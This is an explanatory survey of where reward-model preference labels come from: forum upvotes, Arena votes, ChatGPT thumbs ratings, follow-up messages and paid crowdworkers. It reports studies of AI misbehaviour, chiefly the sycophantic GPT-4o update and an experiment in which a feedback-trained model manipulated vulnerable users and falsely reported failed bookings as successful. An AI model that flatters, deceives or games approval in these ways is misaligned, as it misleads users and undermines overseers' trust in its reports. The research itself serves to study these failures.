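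An artificial boost made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial negative ratings had no matching effect, because users tended to correct them. Herding on this site therefore mostly inflated scores. Its strength varied by topic and by whether the voter regarded the commenter as a friend or an enemy. The artificial ratings changed people's opinions, but they also led more people to vote, so some of the effect came from a change in who voted.

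Suppose two replies deserve the same score of 12, but an early upvote lifts one by 25%, to 15. In SHP, that reply would count as the preferred one if it was posted after the other. Requiring the preferred reply to have at least twice the other's score would exclude the pair. This filter offers less protection when scores are low, because a lead of 4 to 2 passes with a difference of only two votes. Herding also increases the influence of the most active users. If they vote early and favor confident answers, later voters may reinforce that preference without sharing it.

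According to the Stanford documentation, the votes in SHP came from people who could see the running total, so they may differ from the votes the same people would cast independently. Independent votes would be the better guide for a developer who wants a model to please individuals in private conversations.

### Why people post and vote

People who reply on a forum write for an audience, and they can win its approval by being entertaining or agreeing with the regulars, as well as by being right. Voters have even less at stake. They are unpaid, and nobody tells them what to look for or asks them to read both replies. Most of them did not ask the question either. Someone who asks about a sister who borrows money has to live with the advice, but bystanders decide which reply is treated as better. On StackExchange the asker can accept an answer, but the WorldPM data gives that acceptance no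 more weight than a stranger's upvote.

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, see this lack of supervision as an advantage. A labeller who knows that a company will read their answers may recommend a nature documentary for a relaxing evening, even though they would watch a reality show themselves. Forum users vote for their own reasons, so the wish to look respectable should affect their votes less. That seems right for matters of taste, but sincerity helps less with questions of fact, because a voter can sincerely prefer a false answer.

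Forum users also write the replies they vote on, whereas language models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF. Two strangers' replies usually differ more in opinion and experience than two answers from one model, so forum pairs can measure preferences that model-written pairs often miss. But much of what wins votes doesn't suit a chatbot. One of the replies about sugar begins with its writer's life in Brazil and work as a pastry chef. Movva and colleagues found that anecdotes gain votes on Reddit, but a model that learns to write them has to invent the experiences they describe.

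### The same model trained on three forums

To compare forums, Wang and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on 800,000 pairs from each of Quora, Reddit and StackExchange. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each reward model scored the right answer higher, where guessing would score 50%. The LMArena column shows how well each model predicts chatbot users' votes, and the correct-answers column uses questions with checkable solutions. RewardBench and RM-Bench are mixed tests of chat, reasoning and safety.

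| Training pairs | LMArena votes | Correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

StackExchange did best on every test, and its mathematics site alone did about as well as the whole network, even at predicting votes on general chat. The low Reddit score for LMArena is surprising, because Movva and colleagues found that voters on the two sites favour similar features. Similar preferences are evidently not enough for a model trained on one site's replies to predict votes on the other's. The comparison covers whole sources, so it can't show whether StackExchange's lead comes from its voters,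 moderators or subjects. The missing time correction may also have lowered some forums' scores more than others'.

For the filtered rows, the researchers scored every pair with an existing reward model and removed those where it disagreed with the voters. Filtering raised Quora to the level of StackExchange, which barely changed. But Wang and colleagues argue against filtering. A model trained only on the removed pairs scored far below 50%, and reversing its choices made it nearly as accurate as the others. They conclude that the removed votes reflect real human preferences rather than noise. But this result doesn't rule out noise. If voters had flipped coins, the removed pairs would still be those where the votes contradicted the reward model, so a model trained on them would still learn the opposite of the reward model's preferences. The result does support their narrower warning that filtering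 replaces the crowd's preferences with those of the reward model.

### What more votes can and can't teach

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. The results depended on the kind of test:

- **Finding flaws:** On answers with planted factual errors, and on answers that were off topic or incomplete, all three models kept improving as they saw more data.
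- **Objective questions:** On six tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, the 1.5B model did not improve on any, the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all six.
- **Subjective preferences:** On LMArena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness, more data brought no steady gain at any size, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B one.

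The researchers suspect that style explains the subjective results. Longer answers win somewhat more often on StackExchange, and a reward model quickly learns to use length as a shortcut. Early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy rose on the second group and stayed about level on the first. A reward model that comes to rely less on length will look worse if the people or models judging it still favor long answers.

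To test this, Wang and colleagues predicted the judgements from the reward model's score together with length, lists, headings and bold text, giving each the weight that best fitted the test labels. With style accounted for, the 72B model beat the 7B model on human judgements but still fell slightly short of it on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question. On the expert ratings, controlling for style made almost no difference, so style can't explain the lack of progress there.

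Another experiment gives their explanation some support. The reward models chose the best of 256 answers to each prompt, and an AI judge rated the choices. The chosen answers got shorter as training went on. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction, the 72B model peaked at 0.6 million.

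Style thus seems to hide some of the benefit of a larger model, but it doesn't explain why extra votes stopped helping. A simpler explanation may be that the votes of programmers and mathematicians contain limited information about what other people like. An error in a proof is an error no matter who reads it, so each new pair can help a model spot errors elsewhere. But once a model has learned how StackExchange's members weigh brevity against warmth, another ten million of their votes won't show how LMArena's visitors weigh the two.

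### Different communities, different winners

Wang and colleagues describe human preferences as "domain-agnostic" because reward models trained on different parts of StackExchange scored about the same. But those sites share a format and strict moderation. The builders of Stanford's Reddit dataset warn that a model trained on cooking votes will predict votes about cars poorly. Li and colleagues found that scholarly subreddits favour long answers, support groups favour empathy, and conflict-oriented communities favour sarcasm and directness.

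Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model can use such differences. They collected about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits and used DPO to train two versions of Llama 2 7B. One version received only the question, and the other, ComPO, also received the name of the subreddit. GPT-4 then predicted which version's answer would get more upvotes in that community. They also tested ComPO with the name of a random subreddit from the same topic group, and separately trained reward models with and without the subreddit name.

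| Topic | Reward model accuracy, without and with the name | ComPO beats the model without names | ComPO with a random name beats ComPO with the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7%, 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1%, 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1%, 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4%, 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3%, 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

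Adding the subreddit's name improved the reward models' accuracy by about one point at most. Either voters in all the subreddits in a group mostly favor the same things, or the post already reveals which subreddit it came from. Kumar and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation, since ComPO's advantage was smaller when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the post.

The effect on written answers was larger. Random names did worst in politics, where one would expect communities to disagree most. Adding the name during SFT alone made little difference outside history. The gain came mainly from training on the votes, which suggests that ComPO learned more than each community's writing style.

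Human judges also preferred ComPO, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest tied. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. These judges were guessing what a community would upvote, and many were not regular members of it. They agreed with each other only moderately (0.36 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the r/Conservative result shows that a model trained on all the political subreddits without their names can give answers that suit some of them much less well.

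### Where upvotes are a good signal

Upvotes work best when many readers can check an answer and moderators have already removed the worst ones. They are also useful as a first stage of training, as Askell and colleagues intended. On one test of spotting flawed answers, Wang and colleagues reached 83% accuracy by training on about 7,000 expert comparisons alone, and 90% by starting from their 72B forum model and then training on those comparisons. With 800,000 comparisons from other sources, the forum stage made no difference on that test. In Qwen's own RLHF pipeline, using a reward model with the forum stage raised the finished model's score from 57 to 65 on an internal coding benchmark and from 74 to 78 on creative writing. Wang and colleagues did not examine which of StackExchange's habits the models also learned.

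Votes are a weaker guide to truth when readers can't check a claim. According to Stanford's documentation, the preferred reply in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one, and most replies cite no sources. The documentation also advises against using SHP to reduce harm, because the builders chose forums with little toxic content. The StackExchange models became good at recognising dangerous requests, but late in training they grew worse at judging answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. A developer who relies on forum votes for general quality therefore needs another source of data to teach a model when to refuse.

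## Votes and ratings from chatbot users

When a chatbot's users supply the labels, the person judging an answer is usually the one who asked for it, whereas on a forum strangers judge replies to somebody else's question. Some users vote between two answers on a public comparison site, and others press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a product such as ChatGPT. Many give no rating, but their next message may still show whether the answer helped.

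Users normally judge a response within minutes, from what they can see on the screen. Someone who asks how to answer a sister's latest request to borrow money can tell at once whether the advice is clear and kind, but not yet whether it will damage the relationship. The rating also doesn't include the sister's opinion, though the advice affects her too.

### Who votes on a public arena

The best-known comparison site is LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

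The voters are unpaid and probably come mainly for free access to expensive models, which Arena advertises on its home page. A product manager at Scale AI, a data-labelling company with a rival arena, told Bloomberg that contributors see voting as a perk because such models can cost hundreds of dollars a month (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). People who come for the models have little reason to vote dishonestly, but also little reason to read both answers closely.

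*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and no question mentioned Chaucer. The site also capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. But the mix of prompts changes over time, and the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

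Puzzles and trick questions are common too, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". They make up a larger share of Arena's traffic than of ordinary chatbot use, but their advantage as a source of labels is that the voter usually knows the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know, and may pick whichever answer sounds more certain.

### Reversing a thousand votes

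Arena's voters penalise refusals, even of requests that a model should refuse. Movva and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B as a reward model on the Arena data and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

The researchers then took the 1,000 pairs that most strongly contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%. Its results on the other parts of the test, which include mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

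The prompts, the answers and the training method were the same both times, so the labels caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between refusals and lost votes. It also rules out the explanation that Arena data produces unsafe reward models only because its users write risky prompts. But swapping a label both removes a vote for an unsafe answer and adds a vote for a refusal. Deleting the 1,000 pairs instead would show how much harm the original votes did by themselves. The experiment also doesn't show why people voted as they did, and a reward model that is right 46.2% of the time still gets most of the safety questions wrong.

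The same reversals change the public ranking. Arena rates models on a scale like the one used in chess, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Refusing dangerous requests therefore lowers a model's rank.

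### How the leaderboard acts on developers

A high rank on Arena brings publicity, so developers have a reason to tune their models to its voters' preferences. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

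Singh and colleagues found that large developers often test several unreleased models on the site under false names and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release. Choosing the highest of many scores favours luck as well as quality, because each score is based on a limited number of votes. The researchers measured this effect by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

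Arena rejected much of the criticism. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, and that the paper's largest estimate, a gain of about 100 points, came from a simulation in which the authors chose the spread of scores. Arena calculated that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

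Arena has the better argument about luck, because fresh votes correct for it, but they don't correct the other effect of private testing. If a developer tries 27 variants and releases the one that voters like most, that model fits those voters' tastes better than the others did, even if its training data included no votes. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's team wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on the preference. Clearer explanations would be welcome, but the same selection also favours a model that refuses too little.

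Developers can also train on what they collect. A company that serves its model through its own interface receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier set of rules, companies testing unreleased models also received samples of up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures to see what such data is worth:

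| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard uses an AI model to judge answers to 500 difficult prompts from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves models' performance on Arena rather than in general. Arena objects that ArenaHard involves no human votes, though ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the live ranking. The choice of MMLU is a bigger weakness, because chat data is unlikely to improve exam results much. The comparison therefore can't separate skill at pleasing Arena's visitors from skill at conversation. Open-ended prompts from a different group of users would have been a better test. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, disclose that they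 work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena has changed only some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test multiple private variants and receive conversation data from those tests. Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after release, and publishes a list of retired models. The company also has a larger commercial interest in its users' votes. LMArena launched a paid service in September 2025 that gives developers analytics based on community feedback, and Constantin reports that it was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026.

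### A public arena in French

Most open preference data is in English. French made up about 1.5% of one large set of conversations from Arena's early years. To fill this gap, the French government opened its own arena in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that this arena had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, about 89% of them in French. The government publishes the data openly, after removing the roughly 5% of conversations in which a filter detects personal information.

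Visitors need no account and receive no payment or ranking. Many come through schools, universities and public workshops, and science and education are the most common subjects. The site shows which models wrote the answers and an estimate of the energy they used only after a visitor votes, so this information can't affect that vote.

Termignon and colleagues are unusually frank about what could distort the votes:

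- **The voters:** They are volunteers who tend to be interested in AI already. The site collects no details about age, education or profession, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the population.
- **The prompts:** Some visitors write short questions to test the models instead of doing real work. Because the data may become public, people also hold back confidential matters, and professional uses are probably rare.
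- **The answers:** Voters may favour longer or more confident answers, those with more emojis, or those that arrive faster. Some may vote without reading both.
- **The comparison:** Choosing the better of two answers can hide the fact that both are incomplete, and it may miss safety problems and long-term usefulness.

The researchers don't estimate the size of these biases. Publishing the conversations lets others measure some of them, such as the preference for length, but no later analysis can recover the ages of anonymous voters. Users of the data may analyse the answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones, but they may not legally train on them. Eight of the 25 people who answered a survey about the data had used it for model training, but Termignon and colleagues don't report whether the votes made any model better at French. For now, the case for using compar:IA is that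 developers who want to know what French speakers prefer have few alternatives.

### Thumbs in ChatGPT and the GPT-4o update

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer without seeing what else the model could have written. Ratings come only from users who choose to give them, for whatever reason. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people can press it because an answer was correct or because it supported their view.

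On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

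OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

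Invented numbers show how this can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. Suppose it scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the developer adds the thumbs signal with weight *w*, the candid answer's total lead is

$$1 - 1.5\,w$$

At *w* = 0.5 the candid answer leads by 0.25 points, and at *w* = 0.8 it trails by 0.2. Training amplifies these small gaps. If the penalty for departing from the reference model is set at β = 0.1, a model that began with even odds would end up choosing the candid answer about 92% of the time at *w* = 0.5 and 12% at *w* = 0.8. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

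OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the model generally did well on the other offline tests. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users went well, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Because these partly reflect the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, a flattering model was likely to pass.

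OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to focus more on long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

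The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, because users liked the model in the trial and OpenAI withdrew it days later. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without that signal. Paid labellers can also favour agreeable answers, so dropping user ratings might not have prevented the problem.

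### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied the risk in an experiment the year before. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-style ratings from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The model had been through safety training, but it soon learned to win approval by harmful means. It encouraged some users in self-destructive plans and told others that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

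The researchers give four reasons why real ratings could reward such behaviour. People like having their views confirmed. They rate an answer before its consequences appear. They can't see everything the system does, such as a failed booking attempt. And a few users may deliberately reward harmful answers.

In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved well with almost everybody else, so a developer who looks at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation. Adding safety data during training helped little. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

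The simulation shows that a developer can't rely on the well-behaved majority of raters to outvote a small minority who approve of harmful answers, because a model that can tell its users apart can give each group what it rewards. It doesn't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback so that harmful answers would earn approval, and the vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify.

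### What follow-up messages reveal

Users also give feedback unintentionally, without clicking a rating button. Sometimes this feedback follows a real test of the answer, as when a programmer runs the code, finds that it fails, and pastes the error message back into the chat. But satisfied users often leave without replying, as do users who believed a false answer, so leaving doesn't show that the answer was correct.

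In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers had an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction and told it to choose neutral when in doubt. To find more positive examples, they counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. They also relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had about 186,000 rated answers.

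Because each answer has its own rating, there are no pairs for a Bradley-Terry model to compare. The reward model instead predicts the probability that the rating *y*, from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), exceeds each of the three lower levels. The sum of these probabilities gives the score:

$$R = 1 + \Pr(y>1) + \Pr(y>2) + \Pr(y>3)$$

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. The table compares the larger of the two resulting models with two reward models trained on conventional preference pairs. The figures are percentages, and higher is better.

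| Test | WildReward 8B | Skywork-Reward 8B | INF-ORM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 62.9 | 70.2 |

WildReward does best where a reward model has to ignore attractive style and choose the correct answer, as in the hard part of RM-Bench. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, but WildReward also starts from a newer base model, Qwen3, while the other two start from Llama 3.1, so we can't tell from the table how much of the advantage comes from the data. A cleaner comparison within the study held the amount of data equal and found that reward models trained on ten times as many users consistently scored higher, which supports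 collecting feedback from many people.

The raw feedback had the same weakness as Arena's votes. Users complained when a model correctly refused a request, and the complaints counted against the refusal. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The smaller WildReward model, with 4 billion parameters, then preferred the refusal on 90.4% of test prompts that called for one, compared with 28.5% without the correction.

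The correction also reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts, where the reward model should prefer the helpful answer. The users' labels produced a reward model that almost always favours answering, and changing a few hundred of them produced one that favours refusal too often. The AI model that decided which complaints were unjustified had more influence on whether the reward model favoured answering or refusing than the users who made the complaints.

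## Paid crowdworkers and contractors

A company that pays for labels can choose which workers judge the answers, tell them what to look for and check their work. Payment also changes the workers' motives, because they earn the same whether or not the answer they choose would have helped anyone.

Workers' own values, their instructions, and the shortcuts they take to save time can all shape paid labels. The problems they cause need different remedies. Recruiting a broader group of workers won't remove a bias that the instructions caused, and better instructions won't help workers who have no time to check facts.

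### From recruitment to dataset

For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The researchers screened candidates by measuring how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual or political, for example) and which answers were better. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked which cultural groups and topics candidates felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

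Contractors who passed the screening received training, written instructions and access to a chat room where researchers answered questions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 preference pairs, so one person could supply dozens of labels for a single prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

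Anthropic screened workers less strictly when it made HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes recruiting mainly US-based workers from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, because they expected them to be good judges too, and banned a few who did very poor work. They did not remove anyone for disagreeing about which answer was better. Workers wrote their own prompts, chose between two answers at each turn and continued the conversation from the one they chose.

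To get a broad sample for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online panel for research studies. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Participants talked to the models about subjects of their choice and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

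| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | About 40 contractors | About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data | 1,500 participants |
| Selection | Test that included agreement with researchers | Spot checks of writing | Demographic and national quotas |
| Guidance | Detailed instructions and a chat room | Instructions with examples, but mostly workers' own intuition | None on what makes an answer good |
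| Agreement | 73% between labellers | 63% between workers and Anthropic's researchers | Participants rated their own conversations |

The "human preferences" used for InstructGPT and by Anthropic came from different groups of people. Only 19 of InstructGPT's contractors answered a demographic survey. About half of them described themselves as Southeast Asian, and roughly three quarters were under 35. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. In Anthropic's survey, 82% of 115 general workers and 68% of 28 regular workers were white.

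### What agreement rates measure

Slocum and colleagues' figure of 37% disagreement in HH-RLHF seems to come from the 63% in the table. If so, it measures how often workers disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other.

Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each labeller finds it with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Two labellers then agree with probability

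$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If labellers make errors independently, an agreement rate of 73% implies that each is right about 84% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 76%. High agreement is evidence against careless clicking, but labellers who share a bias also agree with each other. If they all favour confident answers, they will agree more often and make the same mistakes.

Companies often check workers by measuring how often they agree with researchers, who label a small set of examples and mix these into the work. Anthropic found this hard to apply to open-ended conversations. When it had workers review each other's choices, those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. Removing these workers would have made the labels more consistent because the remaining conversations would have been easier.

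Screening for agreement can also remove people because of their opinions. A hypothetical test might have 100 comparisons, 30 on contested moral questions, and a 75% cutoff. A candidate who matches the researchers on 63 of the 70 routine items but disagrees on every contested one scores 63% and fails. An equally careful candidate who shares the researchers' moral views scores 93%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT partly reflects their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases.

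### The workers' own values

PRISM is the best of the three datasets for studying people's own values, since nobody told the participants what a good answer was. Some of them happened to ask almost the same question, such as a group of 14, half of them religious, who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people in such groups still preferred different answers.

The ranking of the 21 models also changed with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Chance may explain part of these shifts, because even random samples of 100 people differed considerably on which of the top ten models was best. The subject of the conversation affected the ranking too. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not when participants could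 ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Kirk and colleagues tested how letting a narrow group choose a model affects other people. They repeatedly drew small groups of participants, let each group pick its favourite model and checked how others had rated that model. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that the US sample as a whole liked less than the models picked by 100 representative Americans. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that the whole sample rated slightly higher on average than the representative groups' picks, but these models were worse for non-white participants. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this difference. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the answers shown.

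The participants had also written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts all 1,500 statements by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should seem human and how strict its safety limits should be.

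Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such differences. They also argue that commercial models still inventing facts is a sign that current methods fail to identify what people want. The second argument is weaker, since a model may invent facts because it can't tell what is true, even when people clearly ask for accuracy. The percentages are rough because the statements averaged 40 words and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them (Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

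### What instructions change

Labels can also reflect an employer's priorities. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions might choose a detailed answer to a dangerous request during data collection and reject it during the evaluation, without any change of opinion.

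Instructions to contractors may also help explain why InstructGPT sometimes hedges. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility". This is plausible, but they did not train a comparison model on labels collected without that instruction, and they call for more research on how instructions affect behaviour.

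In HH-RLHF, the instructions given to workers affected the conversations as well as the labels. For the harmlessness half of the data, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful answer at each turn. The conversation continued from that answer, so it tended to get worse, and the data contained few examples of a model handling a bad situation well. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers choose the better answer instead.

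The closest thing to a controlled test used an AI judge in place of workers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B using a judge whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them made the model wrongly agree with users about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Human workers may respond to instructions differently, but the result shows that telling a grader to favour supportiveness can lead it to reward agreement when the user is wrong.

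Workers don't always follow instructions. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them that the model invents websites. They still often preferred answers with broken links, though clicking on a link is one of the easiest checks to make.

### Pay, time and shortcuts

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that paying MTurk workers per task rewarded quicker conversations. MTurk supplied only about half of Anthropic's regular workers but 80–85% of their weekly comparisons, so the way Anthropic paid people affected whose preferences filled the dataset. The other workers were hired through Upwork and could be paid by the hour, which the researchers found made it easier to encourage high-quality work. They did not compare the accuracy of the two groups' labels, so it isn't clear how much the faster work reduced quality.

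Better pay doesn't guarantee attention. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) paid 400 Prolific participants the equivalent of $15 an hour to compare scientific abstracts. Two items contained an instruction to click the left button. The researchers excluded 158 people for failing this check and another 18 for repeatedly answering faster than anyone could have read the texts. Their total exclusion rate of 46.8% is in line with earlier research on online workers. A preference dataset built without such checks could contain many labels from people who barely read the answers.

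Workers who rate answers in a hurry can still be influenced by tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which people marked errors in generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted the error judgements, and people preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive, which would follow if a reward model gives confident answers higher scores.

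Some labels that favour sycophantic answers may come from workers who lacked the time or tools to tell that the answers were false, rather than from a taste for flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user in a prompt. Five crowdworkers compared a persuasive answer that supported the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They had no internet access, because the study was designed to test how well people judge subjects they don't know. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had not stated these beliefs themselves, so the false answers were not flattering them.

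Workers can also ask a chatbot to do the job for them. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from submitting survey answers written by a language model, but that alone doesn't establish how many complied. If a worker copies a chatbot's choice between two answers, the dataset records a machine's preference as a human one. An attention check may not catch this, since the chatbot reads every sentence.

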